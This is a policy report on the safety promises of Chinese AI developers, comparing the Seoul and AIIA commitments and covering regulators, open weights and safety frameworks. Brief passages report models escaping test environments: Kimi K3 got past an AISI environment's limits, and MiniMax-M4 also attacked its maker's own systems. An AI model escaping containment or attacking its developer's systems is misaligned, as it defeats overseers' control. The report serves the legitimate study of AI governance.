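# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and state guidance over them

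## Which companies and state bodies are involved?

Since 2024, Chinese companies that build advanced AI models have made public promises about safety. In May 2024 the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the AIIA Commitments), organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body under the guidance of the industry ministry. Chinese officials also direct these companies through law, licensing and less formal means. Anyone abroad who wants an agreement on advanced AI therefore needs to know how far such a company can make and keep its own promises.

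### The developers

In the United States, the main competitors for the best model are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of companies with competitive models. Ten of them come up repeatedly in the history of the safety commitments.

Four of the companies already ran large online platforms before they trained language models. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service and makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and its current model is Hy4. Baidu runs a search engine and makes the Ernie models. Alibaba and Baidu released new models in November 2026, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly survey by the state news agency Xinhua. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and a video generator called Seedance. It paused Seedance's worldwide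 release in 2026 after Hollywood studios threatened to sue.

The other six are start-ups, although Zhipu and MiniMax have been listed on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In June 2026 its GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*). DeepSeek began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, and few people had heard of it before its models made American technology shares fall sharply in early 2025. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax makes the M series, most recently M4. StepFun, in Shanghai, also trains its own family of models. The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023, but the company stopped training the very largest models in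 2025 and turned to business applications.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Whether any Chinese model met that definition in late 2026 depends on the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. In early December, the best Chinese model on that index, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42. In January, the best Chinese model had trailed the leader by only four points.

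Some of that change comes from the newer index, which gives 60 percent of its weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex agent tasks, meaning long jobs in which a model acts on its own. Huxiu describes these as weak spots for Chinese models. But some of the change is real, since the best American score rose by seven points in a little over a month and the best Chinese score rose by one.

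Users see much less of a difference. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model in the week to 22 November. It was 22nd with 1,488 points, against 1,527 for the leader, a version of Google's Gemini 4, according to ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By the usual formula for such scores, voters would pick the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the national gap at around 3 percent in October, but such a figure depends so heavily on the choice of test that it is weak evidence of the gap's size.

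Chinese models are also widely used. In July, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers rent access to hundreds of models, all came from China, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Their makers were Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and the phone company Xiaomi.

For safety, the most telling comparison is probably on dangerous skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was about as capable as a model Anthropic had released in June. So a Chinese company can trail the leaders on a general index and still offer capabilities that were at the frontier half a year earlier.

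### Open weights, hosted services and safety tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. When a developer publishes them (open weights), anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service, which people use through the developer's own website, app or programming interface. With a hosted service, the developer can filter requests and cut off a customer. Many developers do both with the same model.

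Open weights weaken any promise about how people will use a model, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. AISI estimated in July that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open weights also have benefits. The model repository Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion into its systems in July, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

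Developers look for dangerous behaviour partly by red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose. Testers may, for example, try to get it to help with a weapon or see whether it will escape a closed test environment. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of an AISI test environment in August 2026.

A safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model shows them. A risk threshold, or red line, is the level of risk or capability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. DeepSeek published a summary of such a policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a system. Under one threshold, if a new model equals or beats the strongest existing open-weight model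 in one of these areas, an internal ethics committee must approve the release of its weights (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The committee draws its members from DeepSeek's own management and teams and can invite outside experts. Liu doubts whether any developer will stick strictly to its own rules when they conflict with its commercial interests.

### The state bodies and their powers

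The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has more direct control over developers than any other official body. It regulates online content and public AI services, and companies must register a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the Chinese public. Regulators get access to the model before release, and the CAC can keep the product off the market because both its provincial and national offices must approve it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), an annual review from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, likens the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

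The commerce ministry administers China's export controls, which cover certain technologies as well as goods, so it can require a company to obtain a licence before transferring a controlled technology abroad.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the sector's growth and writes many of its technical standards. In December 2024 it set up a committee for AI standards with a working group on safety and governance. The committee's draft plan of March 2025 included standards on topics such as risk classification and agent safety, to be produced within two to three years. MIIT can also reward companies. In November 2026, it and other departments named 34 factories to an official list of leading "smart" plants.

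The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under MIIT, has evaluated AI products since 2018. It can grade models but cannot fine anyone or forbid a release. Companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American safety institutes. The survey rates CAICT's influence over the industry as probably high, because CAICT also manages AIIA.

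AIIA brings together companies and academic institutions. It can invite companies to sign a text, but the text it launched in December 2024 has no binding enforcement mechanism, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

The newest body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT. Concordia AI reported at the time that the network claimed government backing, but that its domestic mandate and testing capacity were unclear. It has no known power to compel companies, so it would have to influence developers through persuasion and its members' standing.

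CAICT works under the ministry, leads the industry alliance and helped found the network that talks to foreigners. A foreign visitor who meets what look like a regulator's adviser, an industry group and a scientific association could therefore be dealing with CAICT in all three.

### Promise, self-discipline and law

Some obligations bind companies much more strongly than others. Voluntary public promises, such as the Seoul Commitments, are among the weakest. A company that breaks one loses face and perhaps customers, but no authority will punish it.

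Registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the clearest example of a binding legal requirement. According to Concordia AI, the assessment required for registration in 2024 dealt mainly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations, while loss of control over AI and AI's potential to help with biological weapons appeared chiefly in voluntary texts. China still has no general AI law, but in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that the country was speeding up research into broader legislation.

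Chinese officials and companies call the practice in between 行业自律 (*hangye zilü*), usually translated as "industry self-discipline". An industry association draws up a code, its members sign it, and the association follows up, generally with the backing of a government department. In a well-known early case, the Internet Society of China organised a 2002 pledge in which internet companies promised, among other things, not to spread material that might endanger state security. Officials often use self-discipline to make their expectations known before they write them into law, or instead of doing so, though English speakers tend to hear "self-regulation" in the phrase and think of an industry keeping the government out.

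The AIIA Commitments are voluntary on paper. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as their safety teams and test data. A company could have ignored the request without breaking any law, but its managers might have thought that unwise because CAICT belongs to the ministry that oversees their industry.

A document that is not a law can gain much of a law's effect. For example, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document on testing generative AI in February 2024, and models had to pass questions on the risks it lists before they could be registered. Something similar could happen to a safety pledge, and a company that signs one in China may well have that in mind.

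### Why a company's independence matters

An independent counterpart is a company that can enter an agreement, carry it out and answer for it without the state's consent at each step. The idea matters because governments have been slow to reach agreements on AI. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden announced an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, the delegations first met in May 2024, and that November the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. That is a real result, but it covers one use of AI and took a year, which is longer than the gap AISI measured between closed and open models on cyber tasks. Almost two years later, in September 2026, American and Chinese officials were preparing for talks at which they would still be arguing over each other's AI policies.

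Companies can move faster, and some American ones have begun to hold back on their own. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January to gain time for safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. The worry is that competitors will use the pause to catch up. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They argue that China's capability is partly homegrown and partly comes from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). They want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. A deal that included the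 Chinese developers would ease the worry about catching up much more directly.

An agreement between Chinese and American AI companies would work only if the people who signed it, on both sides, had the power to keep it. If Zhipu or DeepSeek agreed with an American company to hold back a certain kind of model, but Chinese officials could overrule that decision the following week, the American company would have given something up in return for very little. A promise backed by a ministry might be worth more than one from a start-up acting alone, because the ministry could make competitors keep to it as well. But then the real partner to the agreement would be the Chinese state, and the companies would again have to wait for governments.

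## What did Zhipu sign in Seoul?

On 21 May 2024, Zhipu promised to set limits on the risks from its most advanced models and to hold back any model it could not keep within those limits. It also promised to publish a safety framework by the next international AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. As of June 2026, it had not published one.

The Seoul Commitments are about a thousand words long. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy that lists the first sixteen signers, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The eight numbered commitments are grouped under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, organise themselves to do so, and are open about it with outsiders.

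### The eight commitments

Commitments I to V are about managing risk. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). It sets thresholds for severe risks and keeps checking how close its models are to them. It has to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them (II). It also has to describe its safeguards for keeping a model below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its unreleased weights from theft (III).

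Commitment IV covers a model that reaches a threshold anyway. The company may continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In Commitment V, the company promises to keep improving how it carries out the first four commitments.

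OpenAI's safety framework illustrates how a threshold works. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then reduce the risk sufficiently before deploying the model. The relevant passages are quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of such frameworks by METR, a research non-profit.

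In the other three commitments, the company promises to give named roles and enough resources to the people who do this work (VI). It also promises to tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit (VII), and to explain what part, if any, governments, researchers and the public play in its risk assessments (VIII).

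The signers also endorsed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. Only the safety framework had a deadline, so it is the easiest promise to check.

### No monitor, no penalty and no common threshold

Each company checks its own compliance. The British and South Korean governments secured the signatures, but nothing in the text lets them inspect a company or remove it from the list of signatories. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but added that governments would obviously need to regulate as well. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said in the same announcement that the text would hold developers accountable for their most powerful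 systems, but the only apparent penalty for breaking the promises is the embarrassment of being publicly listed as having done so.

The signers did not agree on a common threshold either, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. Each company sets its own, and these differ widely. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gives some of the definitions. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Elon Musk's company xAI sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a little over a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A model could therefore exceed xAI's threshold and stay well below OpenAI's, with both companies keeping their commitments. In the UK government announcement, Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher on AI ethics,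 argued that thresholds need to be compatible across companies and countries.

The text also covers only frontier models, so a company that trails the leaders could argue that none of it applies yet. That would be a poor excuse for not publishing a framework, because Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada were not at the frontier either and both published one.

### Why only one Chinese company signed

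According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they realised that the agreement would need them. They wanted more than one Chinese company to sign, but only Zhipu did. Zhipu ranked third in China in sales of language models to businesses, but it was far smaller than Alibaba or Tencent.

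Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the others' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". He does not name the companies that the organisers asked or report what they answered. He makes two observations about Chinese policy that might explain the absence.

One is about red lines, which are central to the Seoul Commitments. Singer suggests that the later AIIA Commitments put less weight on red lines partly because they may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Officials were still worried about the damage from their crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. A company deciding whether to sign in Seoul could also have worried that red lines would look too restrictive.

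The other explanation is that in May 2024 Chinese companies were waiting for a Chinese text to sign, rather than refusing the substance of the Seoul commitments. Chinese officials often launch a domestic version of an international project before they join the international one, because a policy has more legitimacy at home if they can trace it to Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the first AI safety summit, in Britain. Seventeen Chinese companies had a Chinese text to sign in December 2024.

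The timing makes the second explanation more convincing, although neither explains why Zhipu was different. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, may be more willing than others to sign such statements. In the British announcement he wrote about aligning AI with human values and ethical standards. After October 2025 he also signed an open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. No other leader of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute index had signed it by June 2026.

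### What China's government did at the summit

Chinese officials went to Seoul, but China joined neither of the two statements that governments agreed there.

Leaders met by video on 21 May and adopted the Seoul Declaration, a general statement about cooperation on AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as parties, but not China. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical weapons or one that escapes human oversight.

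China is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The law firm Freshfields also noted its absence in a summary of the summit. The announcement confirms that people from China's government, universities, civil society and leading companies attended in person, and that China took part in that day's safety discussions, but it gives no reason why China did not sign. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, so it evidently had no objection in principle to joining a text from these summits.

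Zhipu was the only one of the sixteen companies whose government did not sign the ministerial statement. The other fifteen had their headquarters in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, all of which signed it.

This matters because the Seoul Commitments give a role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should consider the results of that government's tests, set their thresholds with its input where appropriate, and share details with it that they cannot publish. The thresholds should also be in line with any relevant international agreements that the government has joined.

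Zhipu's home government is the Chinese government, so Zhipu could follow the commitments faithfully while Chinese officials helped set its thresholds and saw information that foreigners did not. An American company could do the same with the US government, but American officials had at least agreed with 26 other governments to look for common thresholds. Chinese officials had not, so Zhipu might have complied fully and still ended up with thresholds that nobody abroad recognised.

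Zhipu's signature is still some evidence of independence, because it shows that a Chinese company could make an international safety promise while its government declined to join the matching one between states. It is unknown whether Zhipu asked for permission first. The company has state-backed investors and Chinese officials were at the summit, so the government had ways to object. Three well-known figures in Chinese AI, Tse, Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, also praised the promises in the British announcement, which they would probably not have done if Beijing had been hostile. Officials most likely tolerated the signature, which tells us little about what would happen if they opposed one.

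### MiniMax and 01.AI join

In late January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the commitments at the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. Two Chinese companies signed ten days later. The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that officials added new organisations on 7 February. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, the chip designer Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic.

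That brought the total to twenty signers, three of them Chinese. Officials added the new names on a Friday and the summit began the following Monday, so MiniMax and 01.AI had a weekend to meet the deadline unless they had started earlier. The original text sets no separate deadline for companies that signed late. Blaming MiniMax and 01.AI for missing the summit deadline would be harsh, but they have had plenty of time since.

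DeepSeek and Alibaba had not joined by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Who published a safety framework?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the published policies, listed them among six signers that had not yet produced one. A later version listed the same six.

| What the company published | Signers |
|---|---|
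| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

In December 2025, METR again counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were among the seventeen signers from outside China, and none of the three Chinese signers had published one. Three companies are too few to prove much about China. Like Zhipu, Mistral, France's leading developer, signed on the first day and had not published a framework by June 2026.

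The deadline seems to have influenced other companies. Of the twelve on METR's list, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the other nine wrote theirs afterwards. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but all twelve were on the list while xAI's was still a draft, and xAI had replaced that draft by August 2025, before the law passed. Zhipu may have had less reason to please Western governments after the United States put it on an export blacklist in January 2025, but this is a guess about its motives.

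Half of the twelve published frameworks also leave out part of what the companies promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signers had written down all three, as commitments II and IV require: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that four of the six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as a model approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company can weaken its promise without clearly breaking it.

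Zhipu has given inconsistent answers about whether it has published a safety framework. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it chose "Published & Implementation in progress". In the 2026 survey, it chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Zhipu may have been counting the AIIA Commitments as its framework in 2025, or someone may have selected the wrong answer. The 2026 answer is more believable because it agrees with METR's list and makes Zhipu look worse.

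Zhipu probably has a threshold for unacceptable risk that it has not published. In both surveys, it said it had a written policy to inform a regulator promptly if tests showed that a model exceeded this threshold, even if it never released the model. It could hardly follow that policy without a threshold of some kind. OpenAI said it had no such policy.

Zhipu also said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, safe and under control. In 2025 it said it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached AGI. A year later it said the reason was that the field was changing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain.

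If these answers are accurate, Chinese regulators could learn that a Zhipu model had crossed a risk threshold, while a foreign company would not know what the threshold was. Commitment VII does not allow companies to inform only their home governments. They are supposed to tell the public how they manage risk and also give those governments the sensitive details.

In August 2026 Zhipu delayed the open release of the weights for GLM-5.3, a model it compared with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI believed that no Chinese developer had publicly done this before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These steps are close to what commitment IV requires. But Zhipu had published no threshold beforehand,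 so outsiders cannot tell whether it was following a rule or made a one-off decision that it could reverse with the next model.

MiniMax similarly held back some capabilities from the public release of M4 and said it would offer them separately to a small group of approved Chinese research institutions, as Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, for the state-run Global Times. In tests, the model had broken modern encryption schemes, escaped from its closed test environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. Safety frameworks are meant to deal with this kind of result, but Ma describes the restrictions in some detail without mentioning a framework behind them.

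The promise probably matters least for 01.AI, which stopped training the largest models the year it signed. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul but wrote its own risk policy. The policy sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

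## What did seventeen companies promise in December 2024?

On 24 December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed the AIIA Commitments, a Chinese set of safety promises. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks, and do safety research. Unlike the Seoul Commitments, which DeepSeek did not sign, the AIIA Commitments do not include a promise to hold back a model that a company cannot make safe enough.

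### Who signed?

An English copy of the text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), another name for AIIA, lists the companies by their legal names. Some are hard to recognise. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Under their usual names, the seventeen are:

- four start-ups that train language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
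- five companies that run online platforms or payments: Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent
- four older AI companies: iFlytek (speech), SenseTime and Megvii (image recognition), and Fourth Paradigm (business software)
- four telecoms and security companies: Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, and the antivirus maker 360

Of the seventeen companies, only Zhipu had already signed the Seoul Commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed them about six weeks later, so three companies have now made both sets of promises.

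By July 2025 five more companies had signed the Chinese text, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The total was still 22 in January 2026, when CAICT (2026) published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, its report on how companies should manage AI safety.

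Moonshot and StepFun were not among the 22 signers. Moonshot's absence matters more because its Kimi K3.1 Pro later did well in AISI's cyber tests. An agreement built on this list would leave out the maker of one of China's most capable models.

### The six commitments

The text is about two pages long. It applies to AI models in general, not just frontier models. The Chinese word in its title, 安全 (*anquan*), means both safety and security, which helps explain why promises about encryption appear next to promises about testing models. None of the six commitments has a deadline or sets a standard that a model has to meet.

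Under Commitment I, which covers risk management, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. It also promises to set "safety risk baselines" and to take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases a model openly. An outsider could check some of this if the company published the leader's name and the size of the team, but would also need to know whether the leader can delay a release. Open releases are easier to examine, since anyone can download the weights and test how quickly the safeguards can be removed. However, the text doesn't define "appropriate", so a company could argue that a warning in the documentation was enough.

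Under Commitment II, specialists red-team each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the company gives priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company that sells a model to hospitals should therefore test how often it invents medical facts. In CAICT's tests, language models made things up in more than 10 percent of their outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 percent.

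Weapons and cyberattacks do not appear in Commitment II. To check compliance, an outsider could look for a test report from before each release and try to repeat some of the tests. But the companies promised only to run tests, so a company could release a model that did badly on them without breaking this commitment.

In Commitment III, which covers data, companies promise to look for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt the data they handle in running their services, limit access to it, and prevent their models from revealing it. If researchers can extract private data from a model, the company has failed to keep the last of these promises, but a failed attempt proves much less. Only an auditor with access to the company's systems could tell whether it encrypts its files and screens its training data.

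Commitment IV makes similar promises about infrastructure. Companies promise to monitor the software and hardware on which their models run, have testers regularly try to break in, and keep an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. CAICT's report describes one weakness of the kind these testers look for. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, left a network port open by default and did not ask for a password, so strangers could steal data from a private copy of a DeepSeek model or feed it false information. Companies also promise to "report" the weaknesses they find, but the text does not specify to whom. Nor does it require them to publish reports on past incidents, which would be the best evidence for an outsider.

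Commitment V, on transparency, is the easiest to check because anyone can read what a company publishes. Each company promises to disclose its safety measures and describe each model's capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks. It can describe the risks in the model's documentation or in a service agreement, so a line in the terms of service warning that answers may be wrong would count towards keeping the promise, though a safety researcher would learn almost nothing from it.

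Finally, in Commitment VI, companies promise to study the risks of frontier applications, such as agents and embodied intelligence (AI that controls a robot or another machine), and to share what they find. The risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Published research would be good evidence of compliance, but the text sets no minimum, so a single paper might be enough.

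### How the promises compare with Seoul's

The table sets the Chinese text against AGORA's copy of the Seoul Commitments.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra tests for large models |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and specialised teams |
| Testing | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-teaming before each release or update |
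| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no definition |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Data | Little detail | Checks for poisoning, encryption and access controls |
| Infrastructure | Cybersecurity, especially for unreleased weights | Monitoring, break-in tests and an emergency plan |
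| Open releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Publication | A safety framework by the next summit | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks, with no deadline |
| Governments | Share sensitive details with the home government, as appropriate | No specific promise |

Some of the wording is so close that Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. In Seoul, for example, companies promised to report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to build AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges". The Chinese signers promised to give clear information on nearly the same three points and to help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". Both passages correspond to Seoul's list of existing good practices, which companies could endorse without changing much. The Chinese version has no equivalent of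 Seoul's numbered commitments on thresholds, the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul Commitments in a few places. Its promises on data and infrastructure are more specific, and it covers open releases, which matter a lot in China because so many developers there publish their weights. The Seoul Commitments include no specific promise about what a company should do before publishing its weights, which is a serious gap. The Chinese companies acknowledged the problem, although the "appropriate" measures they promised could mean almost anything.

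The lack of a promise to stop matters more than any of these additions. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and that none of its safeguards reliably prevent this. A company that signed in Seoul would have to keep the risk below the severe-risk threshold it had set, or give up the model. A company that signed only the Chinese text could follow its risk procedures, add the safeguards it had, describe the remaining danger in the documentation and release the model. It could plausibly say that it had kept all six commitments.

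### Are "risk baselines" thresholds?

The Chinese text comes closest to a threshold in Commitment I, where the companies promise to set risk baselines. The English version calls for "realistic" baselines, while the Chinese phrase, 符合实际需求, literally means "in line with actual needs". It doesn't specify whose needs, so a company could take it to mean its own.

In ordinary engineering, a baseline is a minimum standard, such as a requirement that every server have the latest security updates or that every chatbot refuse certain requests. A threshold is a limit on danger. The two can overlap, because a company's minimum standard could be that it releases no model above a certain level of danger.

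CAICT uses the word in both ways in its 2026 report. In its advice on choosing and developing models, a safety baseline is a set of minimum requirements that a company fixes at the planning stage. Elsewhere, CAICT applies the term to OpenAI's safety framework, which it says allows only models of medium risk or lower to be deployed. In the same passage, it advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked the signers in early 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

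Commitment I does not require baselines to work like thresholds, though a Chinese company could write one that does, and CAICT would probably be pleased. The Seoul text requires companies to set thresholds for severe risks, explain their choices and make it possible to check models against the thresholds. A company could keep its promise to set baselines without doing any of this, and it would not have to hold back a model that fell short of a baseline.

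### Did thresholds seem too restrictive?

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was promoting AI, and the tone of the text fits that reading. In its opening lines, the companies say they want to "seize this new round of development opportunities" and present safety as a support for "high-quality development". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that Chinese policy in general puts AI development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety.

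Senior Chinese officials publicly discussed limits on AI. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. That July, the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, and an official study guide added that development must not come at the expense of safety. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared limits on AI to a car's brakes, telling the World Economic Forum that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless they work.

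Chinese institutions and some company leaders also accepted the idea of thresholds. About seven weeks after the companies signed, CnAISDA presented a founding document in Paris that called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe. CAICT was one of the network's founders. By then, three of the seventeen companies had promised to set thresholds under the Seoul Commitments. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a risk framework with red lines for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, among others. That month, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed an international statement calling for red lines that outsiders can verify.

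A narrower version of Singer's explanation still fits this evidence. An official can praise thresholds in a speech, and a research lab can publish them, without delaying any company's product. But Singer points out that earlier AIIA pledges had foreshadowed regulation, so the companies had reason to worry that a voluntary promise to stop, signed by most of the country's big developers under a ministry's guidance, might become law. This would explain why the drafters left out the duty to stop while other Chinese institutions were willing to discuss thresholds.

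Two more practical reasons may have mattered as much. Many of the signers did not build frontier models, and a threshold for help with biological weapons would mean little to a company that makes image-recognition software. The chance of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons is also hard to calculate, as CAICT wrote in 2026. American developers have the same difficulty, but several wrote thresholds anyway, based on what a model can do rather than how likely an attack is.

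The omission of thresholds looks deliberate, although Singer does not quote anyone who drafted the commitments. The drafters seem to have known the Seoul text well, and they left thresholds out again when they had a chance to add them in 2025.

### What changed in July 2025?

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA presented a seven-point version of the commitments, the 2025 Commitments Framework. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains both the Chinese and English texts. The first five commitments are the same as before apart from small differences in translation, so they still refer to risk baselines without defining them. The new version changes the sixth commitment and adds a seventh.

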